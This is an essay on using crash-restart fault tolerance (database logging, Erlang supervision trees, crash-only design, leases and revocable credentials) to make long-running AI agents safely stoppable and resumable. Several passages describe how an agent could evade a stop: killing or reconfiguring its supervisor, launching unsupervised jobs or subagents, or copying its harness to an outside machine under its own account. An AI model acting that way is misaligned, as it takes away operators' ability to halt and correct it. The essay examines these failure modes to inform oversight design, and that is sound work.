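# Crash-restart fault tolerance as a model for interruptible AI agents

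## What it means to stop and resume an AI agent

Crash-restart fault tolerance is a way of building software so that any part of it can crash at any moment and restart from saved records. Databases, telephone exchanges and large websites rely on it. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools through which it acts on files, services or other systems. Some agents now work on a single task for hours or days, long enough that something is likely to interrupt them. A machine may fail, an operator may install an update, or somebody may notice a mistake and want the agent to halt. If engineers can build ordinary software that is always safe to kill, can they build AI agents the same way?

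A company that runs agents wants interrupted work to resume without loss or duplication, while people who worry about agents misbehaving want an agent that should stop to do so and stay stopped. A design can meet the first goal very well and the second badly, because a system that is good at restarting programs will also restart the ones that should have stayed stopped.

### The parts of an agent

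An agent is built around a model, a very large file of numbers that turns text into more text. The file does not normally change while the agent works, and the model keeps nothing between calls, so everything relevant must be in the text it receives each time, which is called the context. The context usually holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. A conventional program called the harness assembles the context, calls the model, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. The tools can be anything from a web search to a bank's payment service. Many agents also have a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where they run code and edit files. The last component is durable state, which consists of the logs, databases and files that remain after the program that wrote them ends.

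Now suppose that somebody cuts the power to the machine on which the harness and the sandbox run.

| Part | What remains |
|---|---|
| Model | All of it; the file sits in storage, often on another company's machines |
| Context | Nothing, unless the harness had already written the text to disk |
| Harness | The program file, but not its place in the task, its timers or its open connections |
| Tools | Remote services carry on, but the reply to a call in progress never reaches the agent |
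| Sandbox | No running programs; files only if they sit on storage that outlasts the sandbox |
| Saved records | Everything that had reached the disk |

The context causes most of the difficulty, since the agent's reasoning about its task may exist nowhere else. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers who run agents on the company's servers, warns that after an interruption the original prompt, the tool call in progress and the chain of reasoning are all gone from memory. Interruptions are also part of normal operation. On Cloudflare's platform, an idle agent goes to sleep after about two minutes and wakes when a message or an alarm arrives, so it "exists continuously but runs intermittently", as the guide puts it.

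An agent's records can help it resume after a crash only if they are stored somewhere the crash doesn't destroy them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company first put the harness, the sandbox and the log of events in a single container, a package that holds a program together with what it needs to run. When the container failed, the log was lost too, so Anthropic's engineers moved the log outside. Now, if a harness fails, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event, so "nothing in the harness needs to survive a crash". However, the harness can select from the log or reshape it before passing it to the model as context, so a complete log does not by itself guarantee that the restarted model receives the same text as before the crash.

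Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined twelve systems that make checkpoints, which are saved copies of chosen state from which work can resume. Some save only what the agent software itself manages, such as the conversation and the list of finished steps. Others save the project files that the agent has been editing, and a few save the whole computing environment, including running programs. None of these checkpoints includes outside systems such as mailboxes, bank accounts and remote databases. If an operator restores a nine o'clock checkpoint at eleven, the agent returns to its nine o'clock state, but any changes made to those outside systems since then remain.

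Many developers of AI agents fail at the basic task of preserving state through a restart, which web developers learned to do long ago. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examines 433 open-source agent systems that run in containers, 265 of which need to keep state from one request to the next. An ordinary restart would wipe that state in 99 of the 265 (37.4%), and replacing the container, as operators do at every update, would wipe it in 110 (41.5%). These figures come from code and configuration files, but when the researchers ran twelve of the systems and deliberately interrupted them, 14 of the 16 predicted failures occurred. All 433 systems use one toolkit, LangGraph, and commercial services may well do better.

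### Four events that go by the name of shutdown

Public discussion tends to treat stopping an AI system as flipping a switch, and Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping look like a single act that takes a machine from running to not running. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, calls for a "stop" button or similar means of bringing a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, frameworks and company policies and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None gave a full account of what an operator must preserve during a stop, or of when the system may run again. These questions matter most for an agent in the middle of a task, and the answers depend on which of four events has occurred.

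A crash ends a running program suddenly, before it can clean up. Usually nobody intended the crash and everybody wants the work to continue, so something has to detect it, restart the program, establish how far the task had got and continue from there. The requirements for recovery depend on what failed. In the experiments of *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a brief break in a connection left the work intact, and the agent needed only a stable name for the interrupted call and a way to resume it. When the process had lost its memory, the agent needed records from outside the process. In every case the experiments compared, recovery failed without the matching mechanism, though each mechanism was tested on failures it was designed to handle.

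Saved records are not enough to restart an interrupted agent. Mastouri and colleagues found 61 systems that run agents as background tasks, and 54 of them had no mechanism for resuming an interrupted run. In 28 of those 54, the saved state would have survived a restart but gone unused.

A pause is a stop after which the agent is meant to resume the same task with the same goal. An operator may want to inspect the agent's work, or the agent may be waiting for a person to approve its next step. The task and the agent's place in it have to survive the whole pause, and someone has to check that the facts still hold when the agent resumes. A long pause is also more likely to turn into a crash, because the server may restart before the person responds. Of the 56 systems with a pause for human input that Mastouri's group could assess, 23 would lose the waiting run if the server restarted during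 the pause.

After a termination, unlike after a crash, nothing should restart the task or, if the whole agent was terminated, the agent. On Cloudflare's platform, scheduled tasks sit in durable storage and wake the agent when they are due. This is useful after a crash, but an operator who wants to terminate the agent must also cancel the scheduled tasks, not just kill the running program. Rented resources may also need to be released. Of 22 systems that rent sandboxes or other paid resources, Mastouri and colleagues found 14 that would leave them running after a kill, because the code that releases them runs only during an orderly shutdown or does not exist.

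The last event is a stop followed by modification, in which someone halts the agent, changes its instructions, its tools or the model itself, and starts it again. The saved state then carries the old goal along with the useful progress, which may cause problems. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users added to, revised or withdrew a request while an agent was partway through a task on a website, and agents built on six strong models often continued with assumptions that no longer applied. This evidence is indirect, because the changes came during a run and not after a restart. But a restart that faithfully restores the old conversation would also give the new agent outdated text.

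Modification also raises the question of who decides whether the change is good enough. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a US government directive. It restored them in stages after training a filter against the weakness the government had pointed to. This case involved a whole service rather than a single agent, but Perez notes that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of conditional return.

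Of the four events, "crash" describes how a program ended, while the other three describe what should happen next. An operator can carry out any of those three by crashing the program. This is part of the appeal of crash-restart design, since one dependable way of stopping would serve every purpose. But nobody can tell from the terminated program alone which of the four events happened, so somebody has to record that elsewhere.

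*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility more broadly, as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. It recommends graded steps, from slowing an agent down to ending it. Reversing differs from the other three abilities, as a simple case shows.

### An agent that pays invoices

A company might use an AI agent to pay invoices that a manager has approved. The agent reads each invoice, sends the payment through the bank's online service and writes a receipt in the company's ledger. If someone kills the agent around the time it handles invoice 1017, for €4,000, the exact timing determines whether the payment has been sent and whether the ledger records it.

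If the kill comes before the payment, no money has moved and the ledger has no receipt. The agent can start again, find 1017 unpaid and pay it, and the company has lost only some time and the cost of a few model calls. Even in this easy case, whether the agent can safely resume depends on the kind of stop. The approval almost certainly still stands if the agent restarts thirty seconds after a crash, but the manager may have withdrawn it during a three-day pause. An agent that then resumed from its old context would rely on an approval that no longer exists.

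If the kill comes between the payment and the record, the €4,000 has left the account but the ledger has no receipt. A restarted agent finds the same ledger it would have found if the kill had come before the payment, so it would have to check with the bank to tell the two cases apart. If it relies on the ledger and pays, the supplier gets €8,000. If it follows a cautious rule and never pays an invoice it might already have paid, the supplier gets nothing in cases where the kill came before the payment. If the agent is terminated, no agent will return to write the receipt, and the books stay wrong until a person reconciles them.

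If the agent is killed after it records the payment, the ledger matches the bank's records and the restarted agent can move on to invoice 1018. This holds only if the ledger is durable. If the agent had kept its records in a file inside the sandbox, the power cut that killed it might have wiped them too, and the company would unknowingly be back in the middle case, with a payment made but not recorded. Matching records also don't help much if the agent was stopped because invoice 1017 turned out to be a fraud, since the company has already paid it and has to ask for the money back.

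The dangerous gap in the middle may last less than a second, but an agent that pays a thousand invoices passes through it with each payment.

### Where the design comes from

Database engineers had faced this problem by 1981, when *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, by Gray, McJones and colleagues, described how an experimental IBM database recovered from failures. Its standard example was a transfer of funds, which debits one account, credits another and adds a line to a history file. Either all of these steps should happen or none. The designers assumed that a crash wipes main memory but spares the disks, and they kept a log on disk from which the restarted system could restore completed transfers and undo unfinished ones. Crashes came every few days, so recovery was routine.

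The method works because both accounts and the history file are in one database. The invoice agent's payment is recorded at the bank and its receipt at the company, so no single log covers both. Gray and colleagues noted that once a system has committed itself to an action in the outside world, such as opening a cash drawer, the only remedy is another transaction that compensates for it. A payment or a sent email is an external effect, a change outside the agent system that restoring a checkpoint does not undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, makes the same point about agents, and only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback mechanism.

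Another approach comes from telephone exchanges. The Swedish company Ericsson needed software that would run for many years without stopping, despite hardware faults, programming errors and software updates, so its engineers developed the programming language Erlang. Armstrong, who began work on the language in 1986, assumed in *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (2003) that large programs contain mistakes that testing will not find. He thought the only realistic course was to divide a system into isolated processes that share nothing, and to provide ways of monitoring and restarting them.

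Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed an extreme version of this approach for Internet services, in which the only way to stop a component is to crash it and the only way to start it is to run recovery. They regarded the design as in many ways a generalisation of database transactions, and they limited it to services that handle large numbers of relatively short tasks, such as requests for web pages. An agent two days into a single task, with much of its progress in its context, does not obviously fit that description. Whether the design suits such an agent depends largely on whether engineers can divide the task into pieces small enough that losing one is acceptable.

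### Stopping an agent that might object

AI safety researchers are concerned that a capable agent, unlike a telephone exchange, might take steps to avoid a restart. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes a definition under which the agent should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

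Earlier researchers wrote at a time when a programmer who found a fault in an AI system could simply stop it and change it. They expected this to become harder as systems gained the ability to interfere. Researchers now test this on agents partway through a job. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests at different points in recorded tasks and examines how the agent responds.

Crash-restart engineers design programs so that stopping them does little harm, and they stop them from outside, without relying on any of the stopped program's code. Corrigibility researchers focus on the agent's goals. With the invoice agent, an engineer would check whether the books could still be corrected if the power failed right now. A corrigibility researcher would ask whether an agent with the goal of paying every invoice might spend the hour beforehand making sure that nobody can cut the power, or that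 cutting it makes no difference. The agent's preferences may matter rather little to whether it stops if the switch, the schedule and the records are all beyond its reach, but if it can change any of them, the engineer's check covers only part of the problem.

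## Supervisors and stops imposed from outside

Candea and Fox summed up crash-only design in two equations, "stop=crash" and "start=recover". They argued that nobody can build a large system that never crashes, so every program needs code that recovers from a crash. Once a program has that code, a clean shutdown procedure is extra code to write and maintain, and an operator could crash the program instead. Programs usually keep a clean shutdown because it lets them run faster. Many Unix file systems, for instance, held some changes in memory to avoid slow writes to disk, but a crash could then lose data and force a long repair. Candea and Fox thought this was a bad tradeoff for a service that has to stay available.

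Crashing can even be the quicker way to restart. The evidence is a casual timing comparison of three systems, in which the crashes destroyed no important data.

| System | Clean shutdown and restart | Crash and restart |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat 8 (Linux) | 104 seconds | 75 seconds |
| JBoss 3.0 (a server for web applications) | 47 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Windows XP | 61 seconds | 48 seconds |

Crash-only design also makes faults in recovery code easier to find, because that code runs at every start. In most programs it runs rarely, so its faults stay hidden until it is needed.

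### The power switch and its conditions

Every component of a crash-only system has a power switch that lies outside it and runs none of its code. The Unix command "kill -9", for example, makes the operating system end a program at once, and turning off the physical or virtual machine has the same effect. A bug in the component can't block this kind of stop, whereas an ordinary shutdown request works only if the component handles it correctly. The switch is also idempotent, meaning that using it twice has the same result as using it once, so an operator who is unsure whether a component is dead can safely kill it again.

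A component that may crash at any time can't hold the only copy of anything important. Candea and Fox therefore put all lasting data in dedicated state stores, such as databases, and leave only program logic in the component. The stores must also survive crashes and recover quickly, or they will have the same problem. For the invoice agent, this would mean keeping the approved invoices, the receipts and the conversation so far outside the harness.

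The remaining conditions keep one component's crash from harming the others. Operating-system processes or virtual machines enforce strong boundaries between components. Every call between components has a timeout. If no answer arrives in time, the caller reports the unresponsive component to a recovery program, which can crash and restart it without first finding out what went wrong. Every request carries all the information needed to process it, an expiry time and a note on whether it is safe to repeat, so that a fresh copy of a component can continue where the crashed one left off.

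Finally, components hold resources only on fixed-term leases, which they must keep renewing. A free email provider might renew an account's lease for six months at each login and delete the data when the lease expires. Processor time is leased too, and a watchdog, a simple and dependable program that checks for renewals, kills any computation that fails to renew. Candea and Fox rule out indefinite leases. Leases are useful for stopping agents because they make stopping the default. A kill signal has to reach the right place, but a lease expires wherever the computation is running, as long as something there enforces it.

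### What cheap restarts are worth

When researchers deliberately caused faults, an early crash-only prototype completed 78% more client requests than a version that was not crash-only. The prototype used microreboots, in which the recovery program restarts one small component and leaves the rest of the system running. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) then measured recovery times on an auction website modelled on eBay. A single component took between 411 and 601 milliseconds to recover, and a group of five that had to restart together took 825 milliseconds. Restarting the whole server process took 19,083 milliseconds.

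The team put 500 simulated customers on the site and injected three faults, ten minutes apart. An average of 3,917 requests failed per fault when the team restarted the process, compared with 78 when it used microreboots, a reduction of 98%. Much of the reduction came from the microreboots' speed, but the rest of the site also kept serving customers while the faulty component restarted.

Fifty microreboots cause 3,900 failed requests, slightly fewer than one process restart. The recovery program could therefore reboot healthy components 49 times for every useful reboot, a false alarm rate of 98%, and still cause no more failed requests than a program that restarted the whole process and never did so by mistake. When a microreboot did not help, the recovery program restarted progressively larger parts of the system, up to the operating system, and then called a human.

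Restarting on suspicion is harder to justify for an agent in the middle of a long task, which can lose far more than a click or a bid. For long operations, Candea and colleagues suggest saving each component's state at intervals. An operator who has done this can kill an agent on mere suspicion. Otherwise, every false alarm loses a lot of work, and the operator is tempted to wait for proof.

### Let it crash

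Armstrong arrived at a similar design through programming languages. Suppose a function must turn the instruction "load" into 1 and "store" into 2, and the specification doesn't mention "jump". Armstrong recommends leaving "jump" out of the code rather than guessing at a sensible answer. Under this policy, which he called "let it crash", the program should crash if "jump" arrives, and another process should handle the problem.

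The policy is tolerable only because Erlang's processes are isolated and communicate solely by messages, so a crash in one leaves the others' data intact. A programmer can link two processes so that if one dies, the other receives a message giving the reason. If the machine running one of them dies, the Erlang system on the other's machine generates the message. The same code can therefore handle both a programming mistake and a burnt-out power supply. Armstrong divides processes into workers, which do the job, and supervisors, which watch the workers and restart them. He considers it crucial that the two can run on different machines.

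Supervisors can watch other supervisors, forming a supervision tree. The most important rule for stopping is that a supervisor stopped by its parent must stop all its own children. Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour*, the current documentation for these trees, describes several restart strategies. A supervisor can restart only the child that died, all its children, or the dead child and those started after it. The choice depends on how much the children depend on each other.

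Each child also has a restart type. A permanent child always restarts, a temporary one never does, and a transient one restarts only if it ended abnormally. The default is permanent, which would be a poor choice for an agent with a finite task, such as paying a batch of invoices, because its supervisor would start it again after it had finished and exited normally.

By default, an Erlang supervisor stops a worker by asking it to shut down, waits up to five seconds, and kills it if it is still running. The "brutal_kill" setting skips the request. Erlang's documentation recommends giving a child that is itself a supervisor unlimited time, since it has to stop its own children first. If a time limit expires before it finishes, some of those children may keep running.

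### One tree, six crashes

Each supervisor limits the number of restarts within a period, because restarting a broken program forever would do little good. Suppose a top supervisor watches an accounts supervisor, which watches two agents, one that pays invoices and one that checks expense claims. The accounts supervisor allows two restarts in any 60 seconds, and the top supervisor allows one in any 600 seconds. Both restart only the child that died, and every child is permanent. Invoice 1017 contains a character that crashes the invoice agent's harness ten seconds after each start.

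| Time | Event | Restarts counted by the accounts supervisor | Restarts counted by the top supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | The agent crashes and restarts | 1 | 0 |
| 20 s | The agent crashes and restarts | 2 | 0 |
| 30 s | The agent crashes. A third restart would exceed the limit, so the accounts supervisor stops both agents and itself. The top supervisor restarts the whole branch | 0 (a new count) | 1 |
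| 40 s | The agent crashes and restarts | 1 | 1 |
| 50 s | The agent crashes and restarts | 2 | 1 |
| 60 s | The agent crashes and the accounts supervisor exceeds its limit again. A second restart of the branch would exceed the top supervisor's limit, so it shuts everything down | None | None |

The invoice agent ran six times, which is (2 + 1) × (1 + 1). A child that always crashes quickly runs as many times as the product of all the restart limits above it, after one is added to each limit. Deep trees can therefore restart a program that keeps crashing far more often than intended. Erlang's documentation, which multiplies the limits without adding one, warns that two levels with limits of ten give about a hundred restarts. The accounts supervisor also stopped the expenses agent twice, although nothing was wrong with it.

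Now suppose that the agent needs forty seconds to reach the bad invoice. No sixty-second period contains more than two restarts, so the limit never applies and the accounts supervisor restarts the agent indefinitely. Erlang's default limit of one restart in five seconds suits programs that fail almost at once. An agent that fails after twenty minutes of model calls would never reach that limit, and each attempt would cost money. Agents need either a restart limit with a period several times longer than they take to fail, or a separate limit on total spending.

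A failure can also stop partway up the tree. A supervisor that exceeds its limit exits with the reason "shutdown", which Erlang does not treat as abnormal. If the accounts supervisor had been transient, the top supervisor would have left it dead after thirty seconds, and the failure would have gone no further.

People who build agent systems disagree about what should happen when restarts keep failing. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a proposed design for organisations staffed largely by agents, adopts Erlang's restart strategies and passes repeated failures upward until they reach a human. It gives three attempts as a trial value. *Wactorz* (2026), whose agents run code written by a language model, sets no limit on restarts. After a run of crashes, the delay before each restart grows to minutes and then to as much as an hour, on the grounds that most outages pass and that a retired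 agent would stay down until somebody noticed. The exception is an agent whose code doesn't compile, which the system reports to the user.

The two approaches also differ in what they restore after a restart. If an Erlang supervisor dies and its parent recreates it, any children added at runtime are lost. *Wactorz* keeps its list of agents on disk and brings them all back after a reboot. An agent that people meant to stop will therefore return too, unless someone removed it from the list.

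Supervision trees appear to work with language models. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that runs on one, with the scheduler, the main reasoning loop and the subagents in separate processes. The agent ran for 23 days without manual intervention, despite 714 timeouts and several crashes. This was a single deployment with no comparison to another design, and it tested recovery from accidents, not keeping an agent stopped.

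### What has to lie outside the agent

An Erlang worker that crashes on "jump" cannot interfere with its supervisor, but an agent may have many ways to do so, because its tools can include a command line on the supervisor's machine. Metere (2026) points out in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* that when an agent submits a job to a supercomputer, each command runs with all the rights of the person who set the agent up. On an ordinary Unix system, those rights include killing any other program that belongs to the same person. If the agent and supervisor run under the same account, each can kill the other with "kill -9".

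The supervisor should run under an account the agent can't use, and preferably on another machine. Armstrong separated workers from supervisors to survive hardware failures, but the same separation also helps protect the supervisor from the agent. Metere, whose company Enclawed develops the runtime, assumes that an attacker who controls the machine running an agent can defeat every control that exists only on that machine.

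The supervisor's evidence should also come from outside the agent. A heartbeat, a regular signal that a program is running, is little help in detecting an agent that keeps repeating the same useless search. Candea and Fox add counters of completed work and prefer to keep them in the state stores and message channels, because a counter inside a component is less trustworthy. The invoice agent's supervisor could count payments at the bank's service instead of relying on the agent's progress reports. Saved state needs protection from the agent too. *Parallax* (2026), a design that separates an agent's reasoning from its actions, prevents the agent process from modifying the snapshots used for recovery.

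Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to accounts and services, can also be controlled from outside the agent. Killing a program does not cancel them. Perez notes that in a deployed agent they are spread over several programs, including the one that drives the model and the connectors to outside tools. An operator who kills one of these may leave the others with working keys to the company's bank account. Revoking the credentials at the bank removes that access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal and technical scheme for delegating authority to agents, treats revocation as a kill switch that depends little or not at all on the agent's cooperation. The bank would refuse the old credential even from a copy of the agent, but only after news of the revocation had reached the bank.

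Metere's runtime grants computing time to each process of a job through short leases. A small supervisor surrounds each process and sends regular heartbeats, signed with a key that a separate hardware device holds. A group of coordinating machines answers with the leases. The supervisor checks the lease every 100 milliseconds, pauses the process if the lease has lapsed and resumes it if a new one arrives. It kills the process if the hardware reports tampering or the coordinators evict the machine.

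If a lease expires by the coordinators' clocks before it expires by the process's clock, the coordinators may hand the work to another machine while the first is still running. Metere's supervisor avoids this by counting the term from when it sent the heartbeat, which is earlier than when the coordinators granted the lease, and by subtracting a safety margin. The process therefore always stops before the lease ends for the coordinators. With the invoice agent, this would prevent an old copy from sending payments after a replacement had taken over.

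A drawback of leases is that a failure among the coordinators can stop healthy work. With two or three coordinators, all must agree, so losing any one eventually pauses every process. Four can tolerate the loss of one. During a live run with three, a machine joined the group before its software was ready, and the system could not issue leases until that software was running. Metere regards this as failing in the safe direction. That is true for stopping agents, but a hospital or factory that relies on an agent might see it differently. Erlang's supervisors instead keep programs running unless repeated crashes exceed the limit.

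### When only the parent dies

An agent that works for hours usually starts other jobs, such as a test suite running in the background, a subagent handling part of the task or a large calculation on a cluster. Killing the agent's main process does not necessarily stop them.

On Linux, a child process normally outlives its parent. The operating system gives the orphan a new parent, so following the links from the dead agent no longer leads to it. Metere's supervisor therefore lists the whole process tree before it signals any process. To kill the tree, it freezes every process, lists the tree again in case one of them started a child in the meantime, and then kills them all. Signalling the agent's process group, a common shortcut, would have missed the calculations that an agent had launched, because the launcher puts them in a separate session.

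A supervisor that dies can also leave orphaned processes running. An early version of the runtime put each supervised program in its own process group. When testers attacked the system, 15 processes of a physics simulation kept running after their supervisors were killed. Keeping each program in its supervisor's group fixed this, because the launcher cleans up a failed job by killing whole groups. A design that lets a supervisor stop an agent therefore also needs a mechanism that stops the agent when the supervisor dies.

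Subagents are harder to reach because each may have its own harness, credentials and machine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the subagents it launched keep running, unseen and unsupervised. It recommends passing the interruption down to them, which is also Armstrong's rule for child processes. But that rule works in Erlang because the supervisor has a record of its children. If a language model decides when to create subagents and no program outside the model records them, an operator has no list of subagents to stop.

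One solution is to require an agent to request each subagent from a service instead of creating it directly. In *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, a trusted core issues each subagent's credential. The credential expires no later than the parent's, and revoking the parent's credential cancels those of all its descendants at once. *Parallax* is stricter and forbids subagents to create their own, so the tree never has more than two levels. Such rules make some tasks harder to divide neatly, but they give the operator a complete list of what to stop. Subagents whose credentials are cancelled can no longer pay an invoice, but they keep running and can use computing time until their lease expires or they are killed.

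Once an agent has submitted a calculation to a cluster, the cluster's scheduler controls the job and will run it whether or not the agent still exists. Metere surveyed 23 systems that let agents use such clusters or control what agents submit, and found none that supervised a job after the scheduler had accepted it. An operator can cancel the job only if they know its number or put a lease on it from the start.

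The smaller the part of a system that an operator kills, the more likely it is that something outside that part still holds a resource for it. In an experiment by Candea and colleagues, one component opened a database connection without notifying the server that managed the component, locked some data and shared the connection with a second component. Microrebooting only the first component left the connection open because the second still held it, and the data stayed locked until the database session timed out. Restarting the whole process would have released the lock immediately.

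### Whether a forced stop needs cooperation

A forced stop, one made with an outside power switch, is meant to work without the program's cooperation, and its final step does. When the operating system carries out "kill -9", the agent's instructions and the model's preferences make no difference. But an operator has to reach that step first, and the agent's earlier actions can determine whether the kill stops everything it should.

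A supervisor has to be intact to stop an agent. The agent could kill it, change its settings or start programs by a route that avoids it. Metere's runtime, for example, wraps the standard commands for launching jobs. It has to refuse any command that would change where the system looks for programs, because the agent might otherwise launch an unsupervised version. An agent could disable its supervisor without wanting to survive. If ordered to free up memory, it might kill the supervisor because it doesn't recognize the process.

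Careless settings can make shutdown depend on the worker's cooperation again. Erlang lets a programmer give a worker unlimited time to shut down. According to the documentation, stopping the whole tree then depends on that worker finishing its cleanup, so one stuck worker can hold up everything above it. If an agent may have to be stopped when its own program would keep running, every shutdown request needs a deadline, after which the supervisor kills the agent unconditionally.

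The operator must also be able to reach every copy and every child of the agent. This is easy to check for a single program on one machine, but much harder for an agent with subagents, remote jobs and access to cloud services where it could rent another machine. Credentials and leases help because the operator does not need to find each copy, but they work only where they are checked. If an agent copied its harness to a machine outside the operator's control and opened a separate account with a model provider, the copy could run without the operator's lease. Revoking its credentials would lock it out of the company's bank account but would not stop the program.

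An intact supervisor that can reach everything it needs to stop still needs a signal to act. Candea and Fox excluded Byzantine failures, in which a component keeps running but behaves wrongly, and suggested handling them by other means, such as running three copies and comparing the results. An agent that pays fraudulent invoices but renews its lease and never crashes would pass every health check in a supervision tree, so somebody has to notice the fraud and use the switch. The same limit applies to Metere's runtime, in which an agent with a valid lease can still compute the wrong thing or misreport a correct result.

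## When a restart clears a fault and when it brings it back

A restart can clear a fault even though it runs the same program with the same mistakes. Many mistakes cause trouble only under a passing condition, such as two operations finishing in an unusual order, and that condition has usually gone by the time the program runs again.

### Faults that go away and faults that stay

The classic argument for restarting comes from Jim Gray's paper *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). Gray worked for Tandem, which made fault-tolerant computers and supplied about four million lines of code to its customers. He guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived testing, so each system would contain several thousand bugs. Yet the average system ran for years between reported failures.

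Gray called a bug that strikes every time a Bohrbug, and one that disappears on a retry a Heisenbug. Ordinary testing catches Bohrbugs easily, so he conjectured that most of the bugs left in mature software are Heisenbugs. To test this, he examined the error logs of Tandem's spooler program on several dozen systems. When one of the spooler's processes detected a fault, it stopped and a partner process retried the operation. The partner failed too in only one of 132 cases. Gray also cited a study of the MVS/XA operating system, in which recovery routines kept the system running after 76% of the software faults they handled.

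Fifteen years later, Lowell, Chandra and Chen were much less optimistic in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (2000). Two of them had picked out 139 serious bugs from the bug reports of three widely used open-source programs.

| Program | Bugs | Strike every time | Need a condition that is likely to last | Need a passing condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache (web server) | 50 | 36 | 7 | 7 |
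| GNOME (desktop software) | 45 | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| MySQL (database) | 44 | 38 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 139 | 113 (81%) | 14 (10%) | 12 (9%) |

One version of Apache, for example, crashed whenever a browser sent it a very long web address, and restarting it would not have helped. A full disk is a lasting condition because it will probably still be full after the restart. Only the 12 bugs in the last column were likely to go away on a retry.

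Gray counted faults as they occurred in heavily tested software, while the open-source figures count each bug once, however often it occurred. The open-source figures may also miss crashes that people didn't report because they couldn't reproduce them. A later study of Tandem's operating system found that many retries succeeded because the backup process had not started from the same state as the one that failed. In those cases, restoring the state more faithfully would have brought the fault back.

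### Saving enough and losing enough

Lowell and his co-authors turned this observation into a theory. They distinguished stop failures, in which a program just stops running, from propagation failures, in which a bug puts the program into a wrong state before it crashes. The last saved state is sound after a stop failure such as a power cut, but it may not be after a propagation failure, because the program may have run for some time and saved some of the damage.

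Recovery from a stop failure depends on a rule called Save-work. Before a program shows the user anything, it must save the result of every unpredictable event that led to it. Suppose a program flips a coin, prints "heads" and crashes. If it did not save the result, it may flip again after the restart and print "tails", and no correct run would have printed both. The program must also save such results before it or any other process saves anything that depends on them.

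Recovery from a propagation failure depends on a second rule, Lose-work, under which a program must not save its state on a "dangerous path". To find these paths, one works backwards from the crash. A step is dangerous if everything that can follow it leads to a crash. It is also dangerous if the outcome depends on something a restart is unlikely to change, such as what the user types, and at least one possible outcome ends in a crash. The dangerous path therefore starts at the last event that might turn out differently on a retry. This can be well before the bug does any damage, so a checkpoint that looks sound can still lead to the same crash every time.

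Some failures make it impossible to follow both rules. Suppose the invoice agent misreads a supplier's account number, sends €4,000 to the wrong account and then crashes because the ledger rejects the entry. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent might read the number correctly on another attempt. Save-work requires the agent to save its reading before it pays, because a restarted agent could otherwise read a different number and pay a second account. Lose-work forbids saving the reading, because the restarted agent would keep the wrong number and crash at the ledger again.

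Lowell and colleagues tested how often the rules clash by inserting faults into a text editor, nvi, and a database, postgres. They collected about 50 crashes for each of seven types of fault. In 37% of the editor's crashes and 33% of the database's, the program had saved its state after the fault took effect. None of those runs recovered, even though the researchers switched the fault off before restarting. All the other runs recovered.

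The team then estimated the share of application failures in which the rules conflict. At most 15% of bugs in the open-source programs were Heisenbugs, and about 65% of crashes in the experiment involved no harmful save. Multiplying the two gives about 10%, so the rules would conflict in the other 90%. The researchers called it "somewhat questionable" to apply bug counts from three programs to two others, as this estimate does. Recovery worked better after faults in the operating system, many of which stopped the machine before they damaged the application. The editor failed to recover from 15% of those crashes and the database from 3%.

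### An old context or a new one

An operator who restarts an agent can restore its old context or start it with a new one. The better choice depends on where the fault lies.

| Where the fault lies | Restart with the old context | Restart with a new context |
|---|---|---|
| A passing condition, such as a dropped connection | Usually clears it | Usually clears it |
| A bad step in the agent's earlier reasoning | Brings it back | Often clears it |
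| A damaged file or a wrong database entry | Leaves it in place | Leaves it in place |
| The instructions, or the model itself | Brings it back | Brings it back |

The second row matters most for long tasks, because models often fail to abandon an early mistake that is still in their context. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and school mathematics. The models did 39% worse on average when a simulated user revealed the task piece by piece instead of all at once. The wording of the pieces explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance. In the piece-by-piece conversations, the models tended to guess at a full answer too early and then rely on that guess.

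One experiment comes close to directly comparing old and new contexts. GPT-4o scored 59.1 out of 100 when it received the task piecemeal. It scored 76.6 when the user restated everything at the end of the same conversation, and 90.9 when it received the same pieces in a new conversation. The model had all the information in the last two cases, so its earlier attempts seem to have lowered its score by about 14 points. Laban and Hayashi advise users to collect their requirements and start again in a new conversation.

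*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation, attributing the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean rather than to a lack of ability. The difference matters little when deciding how to restart an agent, because a misunderstanding also stays in the old context.

The models in the 2025 experiments are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 6.3% of the time after a correct one and 38.6% of the time after a wrong one. Some of this gap may come from patients whose questions were hard throughout.

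In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of restoring an agent mid-task. They collected 619 failed runs of six agents that operate desktop applications and located the step at which each run went wrong. They then rebuilt the state of the computer at up to 25 steps after the mistake, gave the agent its own history and let it continue for up to 100 more steps without telling it that anything was wrong. The agent was in much the same position as one that had crashed at that moment and been restored from a perfect checkpoint.

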